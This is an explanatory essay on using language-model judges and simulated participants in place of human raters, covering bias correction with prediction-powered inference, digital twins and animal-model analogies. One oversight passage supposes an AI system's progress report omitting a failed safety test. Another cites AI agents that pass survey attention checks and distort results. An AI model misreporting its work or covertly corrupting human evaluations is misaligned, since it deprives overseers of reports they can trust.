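The argument from mechanism doesn't depend on any one experiment. Lin's *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists the fallacies as equating token prediction with human intelligence, treating models as the average human, interpreting alignment as explanation, anthropomorphising AI, essentialising identities, and substituting model data for human evidence. The third is the most damaging, and one can object to it without settling whether language models think. A digital clock and a mechanical one tell the same time by different means, so their agreement doesn't show what is inside either or what each will do when the battery runs down. Lin accepts that a close match with human data is necessary for equivalence, but denies that it is sufficient.

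The sixth fallacy comes with a dilemma. Researchers cannot assume that a model's answers represent a human group, but if they collect human data to check, the simulation no longer saves them that work. This is a good argument against abandoning human data altogether, but a weaker argument against checking a large simulated sample with a small human one.

Philosophers made the argument from mechanism about animals long before language models existed. In *Brute Science* (1996), Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued that evolution often preserves a function while changing the mechanism that produces it. Similar function is therefore poor evidence of similar causes, and a result in animals carries over to people only if the species have no causally relevant differences. For example, cats and people can both clear many foreign chemicals from the body, but cats largely lack one of the chemical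 pathways that people use, so a dose of paracetamol that relieves a person's headache can kill a cat. Critics of this kind doubt that genetic engineering will remove such differences, because a human gene inserted into a mouse still depends on the rest of the mouse's biology. They do accept that animal experiments can suggest hypotheses.

The same logic applies to language models, but it justifies less pessimism about them because developers can and often do retrain a model, which they can't do with a cat's liver. So far, though, most of that training has made models less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the participants' choices. Base models,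 which have only learned to predict text, predicted those choices better than the same models did after post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants.

Post-training made models slightly less human-like on average, by 0.11 standard deviations for those trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But across successive generations of Qwen models, the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even as the base models became more human-like. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning, where post-training rewards correct answers but people often make mistakes. Model judges are almost always post-trained, so developers are using the less human-like version. But Centaur, which was further trained on human choices, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not trained on, so engineers can apparently narrow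 this gap if they try.

### Too lifelike to explain anything

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, object to simulated people on different grounds. Even a flawless imitation, they argue, would make a poor explanation. They start from the Bass model, which economists have used since 1969 to describe how a new product spreads. If F(t) is the share of people who have adopted the product by time t, the rate of new adoption is

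f(t) = [p + q·F(t)]·[1 − F(t)]

where p is the influence of advertising and q the influence of people who already own the product. Raising p makes adoption start sooner, and raising q makes it accelerate more later on. A researcher who wants to know what word of mouth contributes can change q and look at the curve.

In a thought experiment, Zeng and colleagues replace the Bass model's equation with 100 language-model agents, among them Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. A step in the Bass model usually lasts a year, but a conversation lasts minutes. If the agents chat freely, they may never discuss the product, and if the researcher restricts them to it, their decisions are partly scripted. Giving them explicit rules for buying makes the conversations pointless. Stony has to stay in character and also change his mind plausibly over decades. At the end, the researcher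 has an adoption curve and a very long transcript, but no parameter like q to adjust. Zeng and colleagues compare the result to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at an almost human robot, because the agents are more realistic than simple rules but still recognisably not people.

This is a strong objection to using simulated people to explain how societies work, but it is weaker against using them as judges. A developer who wants to know which of two answers people prefer may not need an explanation, and Zeng and colleagues themselves think the agents suit mock trials and studies of persuasion. The opacity becomes a problem when a simulated judge gets something wrong. The developer can rewrite the prompt until the error disappears, but has no simple parameter to inspect, so has no good way to know what else the rewrite changed.

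### Lost disagreement

Simulated people who share an identity disagree with one another much less than real people do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. This let the researchers check whether a model told to speak as, for example, a person with impaired vision sounded more like people with impaired vision or like outsiders imitating them.

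For some groups, the models' answers sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. When models playing a person with impaired vision described what life is like for such a person in America, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). Asked about immigration in that role, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because text that names a group is often written by people outside it. They found no such effect when the models judged whether a message was toxic, the task in their study closest to rating AI output.

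The loss of variety was more general, with all four models giving less varied answers than people did on every question and nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five answer categories across 100 responses. Raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, it wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures. These models were from 2023, but later ones show a similar problem.

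Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested 45 more recent models on 20 datasets of human answers. Each model had to predict how a group's answers would divide among the options. The score is

S = 100 × [1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)]

where P is the real division, Q the prediction and U an equal division among all the options. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers one would have to move to turn one division into the other. (In practice, Hu and colleagues average the bottom term over each dataset.) A perfect prediction scores 100 and an equal division scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

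If people divide 80 to 20 on a yes-or-no question, predictions of 62 to 38 and 98 to 2 both score 40, even though the second nearly erases the minority. The overall score also hides large differences between tasks. Claude scored 78 on DICES, a set of human safety ratings of chatbot conversations, but −38 on a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The DICES result is encouraging for anyone who wants simulated safety raters, but the score on the dilemmas is a reason not to assume that it carries over to other moral questions.

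Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Where people largely agreed, this training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew (the correlation was −0.94), and on the most divisive questions the training lowered scores. It began to lower them at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about three to one on a yes-or-no question.

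Wang and colleagues mainly blame the loss on the original training on text, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely answer. Hu and colleagues blame later training, and they are probably right. If 70 per cent of writers say one thing and 30 per cent another, a model trained to predict text minimises its error by giving those answers probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for concentrating on whichever answer scores best.

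If so, some of the lost variety may be recoverable. Dillion and colleagues found that asking a model to estimate the distribution of people's answers generally worked better than asking it the same question 500 times and counting its replies. Models seem able to describe disagreement among people that doesn't appear in their own repeated answers.

For oversight, a description of people's judgments may not be enough. Suppose one reviewer in 20 would notice that an AI system's progress report leaves out a failed safety test. A panel of 20 reviewers chosen at random has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one who objects (1 − 0.95²⁰). Twenty runs of a model that always gives the majority's verdict would produce no objections. A model that correctly predicts a 95 to 5 split does better, but its prediction doesn't show what the 5 per cent noticed. Adding noise doesn't help either. Dubois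 and colleagues roughly reproduced how often people disagree by reversing a quarter of their simulated raters' verdicts at random, but a random reversal is no more likely to fall on the report with the missing test than on any other.

### Whether a stand-in has to share mechanisms

Defenders can reply that many useful models work nothing like the things they predict, such as the nineteenth-century machines that forecast high water with wheels and pulleys. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, uses the term "reliabilism" for trusting an opaque model because of its track record, much as Geyer and Markou would trust an animal model. The tide machines support both sides of that dispute, since they predicted ordinary tides accurately but could not predict a storm surge.

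*Validating language models as study participants*, a post on a statistics blog, criticises researchers who replicate some human results with a language model and then argue that it could approximate human behaviour more broadly. Some sceptics overreach in the other direction. Schröder and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that nobody can feasibly build, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input, but no developer needs a model that does so for every possible input.

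The two sides would predict different results in an experiment where sceptics chose how to change the test cases. Some changes should alter people's verdicts and others should not, and each step would move further from the cases already checked. Developers would record the model's predictions before anyone collected the human answers, and a second group of people would judge the same cases to show how much agreement to expect. If the model matched the human answers about as well as the second group did, even as the changes grew larger, the case for requiring shared mechanisms would be much weaker over that range. If its accuracy fell sharply without warning, or if each repaired model failed on the next set of changes, the sceptics would be right that the earlier agreement was superficial. Hewitt and colleagues' unpublished experiments and Centaur's unfamiliar tasks were partial versions of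 this test. Both favoured the defenders, but neither was designed to make the models fail. Schröder and colleagues did design their test to do that, but the models they used are now old.

Evidence about mechanisms could also help if it were specific enough. Flórez Sánchez describes studies that match activity inside language models to activity in human brains, and notes that such general parallels don't show that a model captures the causes of human behaviour. It would be more useful to change a model's internal representation of whether an argument is sound, then of how long it is, and find that only the first change altered the model's verdict. Researchers would still have to show that the people the model replaces aren't swayed by length either.

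## The case for simulated judgments alongside a human sample

Defenders and sceptics of simulated judgment disagree about whether to trust a model's verdicts on cases that no human has judged. A third group would keep asking people, but about fewer cases. A model judges every case, people judge a random selection, and researchers use the human verdicts to measure the model's average error and remove it. Human verdicts remain the standard, and the simulated ones can make an estimate more precise. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, call the simulated verdicts "potentially informative observations".

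### Why a close match is not enough

*This human study did not involve human subjects* contrasts this approach with "validate-then-simulate", the common practice of generalising from a few replicated human results. The paper accepts it for exploratory work but not for confirming a claim about people, because a match on known cases doesn't rule out a systematic error on new ones.

In the replications by Cui and colleagues, the models recovered most of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had *not* been significant in people. In Willner's terms, they made relatively few errors of omission but many errors of commission.

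Even small errors can distort a conclusion if they vary with what is being studied. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two parties' supporters give more to charity, and a model's estimate is $5 too high for one party and $5 too low for the other. With equal numbers in each party, the average error is zero, but the estimated gap is wrong by $10. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate. An estimate based on those labels was off by about 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. A developer who compares two chatbots runs the same risk if the judge's scores favour one chatbot's style.

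Simulated judgments can safely replace human ones without correction only if the model did not see the test cases in training and its errors do not change the final estimate. The paper takes these two conditions from work by Ludwig and colleagues. Outsiders can seldom check whether a model has seen the test cases, because developers of the largest commercial models rarely disclose their training data. A researcher who could show that the errors do not change the estimate would have little need for the simulation.

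AI researchers often skip the correction too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes how they usually compare a model judge with a small set of human scores, report high agreement, and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that they then leave the human ratings, the best data they have, out of the main analysis.

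### How prediction-powered inference works

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) adapts older methods from survey statistics into the best-known correction. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's medical answers doctors would approve, and can afford 200 reviews. Doctors review 200 randomly chosen answers and approve 66 per cent. A model judge approves 78 per cent of the same answers, so its approval rate is 12 points too high. The model also judges another 10,000 answers and approves 80 per cent. The company subtracts the 12 points and estimates that doctors would approve 68 per cent.

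In symbols, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)]

where f is the model's verdict, the first sum runs over the N cases that only the model judged, and the second runs over the n cases in the human anchor sample, for which there is also a human verdict Y. The second term is the average error, with its sign reversed so that adding it removes the error.

The estimate of 68 per cent is better than the doctors' own 66 because it accounts for how typical their 200 cases were. The model approved 78 per cent of this anchor sample but 80 per cent of the larger set, which suggests that the doctors happened to get a slightly worse batch than usual, so the correction adds two points to their figure. A constant bias in the model doesn't affect the estimate, because the correction uses only the difference between the model's two averages. If both averages were ten points higher, the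 estimate would still be 68.

A poor model gives unreliable information about how typical the sample was, so its adjustment shouldn't always get full weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply it by a number λ:

θ̂(λ) = (average of Y) + λ × [(average of f over the N cases) − (average of f over the n cases)]

Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, setting it to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0.5 gives 67 per cent in the example. The best value is the one that minimises the estimate's variance. If N is so large that the model's average over those cases is practically exact, the variance is

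Var(Y − λf)/n = [σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²]/n

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and model verdicts, and ρ is the correlation between them from case to case. The minimum is at λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, where the variance becomes σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. An average of human verdicts alone has variance σ_Y²/n, so the n human verdicts are now worth

n/(1 − ρ²)

verdicts. If ρ is 0.2, 100 human verdicts do the work of 104 (100/0.96). If ρ is 0.7, they do the work of 196 (100/0.51), so the model nearly doubles the sample. Those are upper limits, which a million extra predictions could not raise. With a smaller supply of predictions, the variance falls by a fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N) instead of ρ².

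The choice of weight matters a great deal for weak models. When the model's verdicts vary as much as the human ones, full weight reduces the variance of the estimate only if ρ is above 0.5. At 0.2, it raises the variance by 60 per cent. The best weight avoids this in large samples, but researchers have to estimate it from the anchor sample and can get it wrong if that sample is small. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the break-even correlation for normally distributed data as 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human verdicts. With ρ at 0.2, researchers need 27 human verdicts to break even.

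Medical statisticians faced the same problem with surrogate endpoints. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference has the same mathematical structure as an older method for trials in which every patient has the surrogate measurement but only some have the true outcome. One of its examples of a surrogate is the peak level of a heart enzyme, which indicates damage to the heart muscle. If researchers measure the actual damage in a random subset of patients, the enzyme doesn't have to satisfy the surrogacy condition, as it would if it replaced the true outcome altogether. A badly chosen surrogate then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

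Ji and colleagues also improve the correction by recalibrating the predictions. They use the human sample to learn how the true outcome relates to the prediction and to other known facts about each case. This helps if, for example, a judge is too harsh on one group's writing and too lenient on another's.

### How much human data the method has saved

So far the savings have been small in studies of human behaviour or opinion. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. The formula gives roughly the same gain for a correlation of 0.35.

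In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the method on three survey questions, about Americans' food intake, their living standards compared with their parents', and the Supreme Court. They used four language models and four ways of simulating respondents, two of which involved further training on survey data. The uncorrected simulations missed the true averages by 35 to 86 per cent, depending on how respondents were simulated. After correction with 100 human answers and the best weight, the typical error was about 3 to 5 per cent.

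That result came mostly from the 100 people's answers. Krsteski and colleagues calculated that adding the simulations was worth, on average, between 1 and 7 per cent more human answers, with a best result of 14 per cent on the food question. An estimate from the 100 answers alone would therefore have been nearly as precise. When the researchers gave the predictions full weight, the combined data were worth about a third less than the human answers alone. They also compared ways of dividing a fixed number of human answers between correction and further training of the model, and found that a developer should use most of them for correction.

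The gains are small partly because people are inconsistent. According to *Validating language models as study participants*, researchers can expect models to help more with labeling text by a fixed scheme, because researchers have usually worked to reduce disagreement between raters beforehand. That is encouraging for developers who want to replace raters, but preferences between chatbot answers can also be noisy.

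In AlpacaFarm, two people picked the same answer about 66 per cent of the time. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to win, differences between the cases account for only 32 per cent of the variance in individual verdicts (2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32). The rest is disagreement about the same case. Even a model that predicted exactly how people would divide on every case could not push ρ² above 0.32, so adding its judgments to 100 human verdicts would give at most the precision of 147 human verdicts. A further limit applies when the judge is no more capable than the systems it scores.

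### Twins that match the average and miss the individual

Digital twins ought to do better, because each is given detailed information about one person. The largest public test bed for them, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions. When participants repeated some of the tasks, agreement with their earlier answers was about 82 per cent. The twins' agreement with the participants was 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of the human figure, a result similar to that of the interview twins that Park and colleagues built.

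*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) brought the same people back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. Each twin was scored by how close its answer came to the person's, as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 74.8 per cent, models given only demographic facts scored 74.6 per cent, and random answers scored 62.9 per cent. The correlation between people and their twins averaged 0.20. At that correlation, combining 100 human answers with simulated ones gives an estimate as precise as 104 human answers alone.

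The twins were more useful for estimating averages. They missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking ten real people. That accuracy would be useful for a first look at a question, but a study of several hundred people already has a far more precise average.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give a name to what such a study would need from its twins. "Statistical substitutability" is the extent to which predictions can reduce the human measurement required for a valid estimate of a particular quantity. To pass, a design with fewer people plus predictions must be at least as precise as the full human design:

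Var(estimate from n people and N predictions) ≤ Var(estimate from n₀ people), with n < n₀

The saving is then 1 − n/n₀. A twin can pass the test of substitutability for one question and fail it for another, so a developer can't show that a model is substitutable in general.

Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 classic experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each comparing two conditions. An overall correlation between people and their twins would be misleading here, because a treatment that raises both sets of answers makes them correlate even if the twins contain no information about individuals. The researchers therefore subtracted each condition's average first, so that the correlation measures whether a twin's answer is unusually high or low when its person's is. Five of the 12 results show how little success at reproducing a treatment's effect is related to success at predicting individual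 differences (effects are in standard deviations).

| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within conditions | Largest possible cut in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Sunk cost | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 | 0.0% |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |

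In the framing experiment, which tests whether people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, the twins came close to the human effect, which is a success by the usual standard of replication. But the correlation was practically zero, so the twins did not help predict which people would answer above or below the average for their condition. Proportion dominance had the highest correlation of the 12, but the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. The median correlation across all the experiments was 0.028.

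Wang and colleagues then set an undemanding test: whether twins could make up the missing tenth of a study that had recruited only 90 per cent of its planned participants. This requires ρ² to exceed 0.1, or a correlation above about 0.32. They repeated the test 500 times for each experiment, drawing a new human sample each time, and the twins never made up the shortfall. In a much smaller design, with 114 of 128 participants, the twins did so in 18 per cent of repetitions for the best experiment, partly because results from small samples vary more by chance.

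These twins used GPT-4.1-mini, an older and fairly small model, and most of the tasks had no obvious connection with the data the twins had about the people they simulated. So Wang and colleagues added a test that should have favoured the models. In a 2020 study by Moore-Berg and colleagues, 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each side thought the other was about twice as hostile as it was. Wang and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.4, each person's party, which is directly relevant to these ratings.

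The correlations were better, but the highest average for any model was only 0.22. The best weighting that Wang and colleagues could find, using all the human data, cut the variance by at most 6.9 per cent. When they had to estimate the weight from a smaller human sample, as a real study would, the predictions often made the estimate less precise. Newer models didn't reliably help. Between two versions of Qwen, the error in the average effects fell from 18.0 to 15.8 points, but the correlation also fell, from 0.195 to 0.187.

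Human data could still correct a bad average. Llama 3.1 8B started about 75 points away from the human results, and 500 human answers reduced the gap to under 7, although the model's correlation with individuals was only 0.017. As in the survey experiments, the improvement came from the human answers. A developer who sees a corrected model agree with human results should therefore ask how precise the human sample would have been without the model.

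### Deciding how many human reviews to buy

Whether a model judge is worth using alongside people depends mostly on ρ. Developers can measure ρ in a pilot study, and guessing it instead can waste money. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work through an example with a budget of $5,000, where a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Their software recommends giving up 30 of the 1,000 people the budget could buy and spending the $150 on predictions for 7,500 simulated participants, which cuts the variance by nearly half. But they invented the data and built in correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77. None of the twins in the Twin-2K-500 experiments had correlations close to these.

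Kim turns the calculation into a plan for evaluating AI systems, as a two-stage design. In the first stage, a model judges all N outputs. In the second, people review a random subset of n. The developer starts from n*, the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision if no model were available, and takes ρ² from a pilot. Kim's formula, rearranged to give the number of human reviews, is

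n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n*/N)

Suppose the target is the precision of 200 human reviews and ρ² is 0.70, a correlation of about 0.84. The developer needs only 65 human reviews with 2,000 model judgments, and 100 are enough with 400. The number of human reviews can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many outputs the model judges. For a judge with a correlation of 0.2, the minimum is 192, so the developer might as well collect all 200.

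Reviewers can also concentrate on the cases where the model is weakest. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria (1 is perfect agreement). With 1,000 outputs, half of a kind the model predicts well (ρ² of 0.8) and half of a kind it predicts badly (0.3), the cheapest way to match 200 human reviews is to buy 33 for the easy half and 61 for the hard half. Such targeting usually saves little compared with sampling everything at the same rate. Kim puts the saving at up to 12.9 per cent when the model is excellent on one group and nearly useless on the other, and about 2 per cent for more ordinary differences.

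If a small pilot overstates ρ², the developer will buy too few reviews and get a less precise answer than planned, so Kim recommends calculating with a deliberately low value. Kim also treats human ratings as the gold standard, and admits that this is often a practical choice. The correction aligns a model's average with the judgments of the people in the anchor sample, including any mistakes they share.

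### What the human sample has to be

The correction assumes that the model's average error on the anchor sample is a fair estimate of its average error on all other cases, so developers have to choose at random which cases people review. The model probably makes larger errors on outputs that a filter has flagged or on which two model judges disagree, so the correction will overshoot if people review only those. Developers have good reasons to send such outputs to reviewers, and Kim's design allows people to review some kinds of case more often than others, as long as the developer sets the probabilities in advance and weights the verdicts to match. Every kind of case must still have some chance of being reviewed, because weighting can't make up for kinds that had none.

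The developer also can't use the same human verdicts both to improve the judge and to correct for its errors. A judge tuned on the anchor sample will make unusually small errors there, so the measured correction will be too small for the remaining cases. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tools for building model judges rarely keep separate sets of human verdicts for the two purposes.

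The anchor sample must come from the target population and cover the right cases. If the target is the judgment of practising doctors, medical students are not a suitable sample. Wang and colleagues measured the models' errors on the participants in the partisan study and used the result to correct the figures for the people in Twin-2K-500. The second group had never answered the partisan study's questions, so nobody can tell whether the corrected figures are right. A correction measured on one AI system or one treatment may fail on the next for the same reason.

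One alternative is more robust to some changes in population. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the anchor sample to estimate how often a judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. If those rates are 90 and 20 per cent, and the judge passes 62 per cent of a new batch, the true share of good answers is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 60 per cent. This works even if the new batch has a larger share of bad answers than the anchor sample, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. They may change if the new system makes different kinds of mistakes.

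Even a perfect anchor sample corrects only the average. The company in the earlier example learns that doctors would approve about 68 per cent of its answers, but not which of the model's 10,000 verdicts were wrong. The average is enough to report a score or compare two chatbots, but it doesn't help much in RLHF, where the system in training learns from a separate verdict on each answer, or when an overseer has to accept or reject a particular piece of work.

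Finally, the human verdicts have to come from humans. Wang and colleagues cite Westwood (2025), who showed that AI agents can complete online surveys by themselves, pass common attention checks and follow instructions to distort the results. A paid reviewer who pastes each case into a chatbot does similar damage unintentionally. Suppose a fifth of the verdicts in the medical example secretly came from the same model as the judge. The doctors' apparent approval rate would rise from 66 to 68.4 per cent, the measured error would shrink from 12 points to 9.6, and the company would report 70.4 per cent instead of 68. The copied verdicts would also raise the correlation between the model and its supposed human reviewers, so the company would conclude that it could safely buy fewer human reviews next time.

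## Whether a lifelike stand-in is a valid one

Sceptics of simulated judgment argue that sounding human proves very little about whether simulated users can replace real people. A developer may nonetheless see little reason to pay real people as well once the simulated ones sound human. Medical researchers have relied for decades on animals that resembled human patients, and in several cases they later found that the resemblance did not make the animals valid stand-ins.

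### The rat that stops swimming

In *Depression: a new animal model sensitive to antidepressant treatments* (1977), Porsolt, Le Pichon and Jalfre put rats in cylinders of water with no way out. The rats struggled at first, then floated, moving just enough to keep their heads above the surface. The next day the researchers put them back for five minutes and timed the floating, which they took as a sign of despair. Rats that received antidepressants between the two sessions floated less. The forced swim test became a standard way to screen drugs because it took two days, needed little equipment and picked out most of the antidepressants then in use.

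The forced swim test measures how long a rat floats, and despair is only one explanation for floating. *Immobility in the forced swim test is adaptive and does not reflect depression* (Molendijk and de Kloet, 2015) argues that the rat has learned it can't escape and is saving energy. If so, a drug could reduce floating just by making the animal restless, and stimulants do reduce it. The timing also fits badly with despair, since antidepressants change a rat's behaviour within a day but usually take weeks to help a patient.

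Geyer and Markou care about prediction rather than appearance, so they could overlook all this if the test predicted which drugs work. Its record on new kinds of drug is mixed. The standard version often missed selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as Prozac. In 1995, when doctors had already been prescribing SSRIs for years, Detke, Rickels and Lucki found that rats given these drugs swam more but did not climb the walls more, so experimenters could detect SSRIs by scoring the two movements separately.

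The opposite error occurred with aprepitant, which blocks a receptor that no earlier antidepressant had targeted. It reduced floating in gerbils, but Keller and colleagues (2006) reported that it did no better than a placebo in any of five trials in depressed patients. Three of the trials also included an SSRI, which beat the placebo, so those trials could detect a working drug. The test did have one notable success. In 1990 Trullas and Skolnick found that drugs blocking the brain's NMDA receptors reduced floating in mice. A decade later, a small trial suggested that ketamine, which blocks the same receptors, relieved depression.

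A laboratory could have checked the swim test against every antidepressant known in 1980 and still not have known what a positive result meant for a drug that worked in a new way. User simulators carry a similar risk. A simulated customer that gives up after the third failed attempt may be reproducing something like human impatience, or following a line in the prompt about when to end the conversation. The two would look the same until a developer tested an agent that apologised well, because a good apology might keep an impatient person talking but would not affect a fixed rule.

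### Bad experiments on a plausible mouse

Motor neurone disease, which Americans call ALS, destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. In some families the cause is a mutation in a gene called SOD1. Mice carrying about 23 copies of the mutated human gene lose the same kind of nerve cells, become paralysed and die at a little over four months. These mice are a much better likeness than a floating rat, because they share a known human cause as well as the symptoms. Laboratories published at least 50 reports of treatments that lengthened the mice's lives, but only one of those treatments, riluzole, had also helped patients.

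Scott and colleagues (2008), in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model of ALS*, tried to find out why. Their institute had tested more than 70 compounds in the mouse without finding one that worked. They analysed records of 5,429 mice and found several things besides drugs that affected survival, including sex, litter, deaths from unrelated causes, and the loss of some copies of the gene. They then used larger and better balanced groups to retest eight treatments, most of them from well-known positive reports. None lengthened survival, and they concluded that most of the published benefits were probably noise.

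A rough calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose untreated mice live 130 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days. With ten mice in each group, a useless drug will appear to extend their lives by at least 5 per cent about 7 per cent of the time. With 24 in each group, the minimum that Scott and colleagues recommend, this will happen about 1 per cent of the time. If laboratories publish only the apparent successes, false positives will accumulate in the literature.

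Poorly run experiments therefore explain much of the failure. The antibiotic minocycline had looked promising in early mouse studies, but in a trial of 412 patients, those who took it deteriorated about 25 per cent faster than those on a placebo. Scott and colleagues' retest in mice also found no benefit, so a properly run mouse experiment would have given a useful warning.

Riluzole had no detectable effect in the retest, which is evidence against the mouse itself because the drug lengthens patients' lives by two or three months. But an effect that small is easy to miss. The mouse also represents only the roughly 2 per cent of patients who have SOD1 mutations. It has been a better guide to treatment for them. Tofersen, which reduces production of the SOD1 protein, was developed from work in these rodents, and the FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 based on a surrogate endpoint.

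Developers can also blame a simulator for differences caused by running too few tests. Two identical agents that each succeed on 60 per cent of tasks on average can easily differ by 10 points when tested once on each of 50 tasks, however realistic the simulated customer is.

### Two readings of the same genes

Researchers also disputed how to measure likeness. *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok, Warren and colleagues, 2013) compared gene activity in the white blood cells of people and mice. The people were 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns, and four healthy volunteers who had received a small dose of bacterial toxin. The mice had been through laboratory versions of the same three conditions.

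The researchers selected genes whose activity changed strongly in the people, and found mouse counterparts for 4,918 of them. The gene changes in injured and burned patients matched closely, with an R² of 0.91 (the square of the correlation, where 1 is a perfect match) and 97 per cent of the genes changing in the same direction. Between people and mice, R² was never above 0.09, and 47 to 63 per cent of genes changed in the same direction, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

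Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reanalysed the same data, keeping only genes that had changed significantly in *both* species. Of these genes, 77 to 93 per cent changed in the same direction, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68. The blog post *Pick one* (2014) quotes their conclusion that the earlier failure was "purely a result of the inappropriately biased methodologies" used.

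The two sets of correlations are on different scales, which exaggerates the disagreement. An R² of 0.09 corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, not far below the bottom of Takao and Miyakawa's range. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of genes, which can produce either team's result from the same mouse data. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 200 of them respond, 170 in the same direction as in patients. The other 800 barely respond, so random fluctuation makes about 400 of them appear to match. About 570 of the 1,000 genes therefore match, or 57 per cent, compared with 85 per cent of the 200 that respond in both species.

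Takao and Miyakawa's figures are still informative, because unrelated responses would agree only half the time, however strong they were. But their selection excludes the mouse's errors of omission (genes that respond only in people) and commission (genes that respond only in mice). This is like comparing a model judge with people only on answers that both rated as clearly good or clearly bad. Seok and colleagues also had a selection problem, because they began with genes that respond in people. When they began with genes that respond in mice instead, the correlations between mice and people rose only slightly, to an R² of at most 0.22.

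In *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016) avoided choosing which genes to compare by using all the measured genes and examining which biological pathways were more or less active. They found a significant overlap in 57 per cent of comparisons between human and mouse datasets, against 96 per cent of comparisons between two human datasets. The results differed greatly between mice. Those infected with *Staphylococcus aureus* matched most of the human datasets about as well as the human datasets matched one another, while those infected through the windpipe with *Streptococcus pneumoniae* did not match at all. It was therefore a mistake to argue about whether "the mouse" resembles people. The best models would probably match less well on new data, though, because Weidner and colleagues selected them using the same data that measured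 their fit.

All three analyses measured resemblance, and none tested whether a drug that helps the mouse helps the patient. Seok and colleagues note that nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to block inflammation in critically ill patients had failed. Their data suggest some reasons for these failures that a match in peak gene activity would not reveal. Gene activity returned to normal within four days in the mice but took one to six months in patients. Mice also survive doses of bacterial toxin hundreds of thousands of times larger than one that has put a person into shock.

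### How often animal results carry over

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often animal studies give misleading results. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen et al., 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Half of the treatments reached some kind of human study, 40 per cent reached a randomised trial and 5 per cent were approved. But positive findings in animals agreed with positive findings in people 86 per cent of the time.

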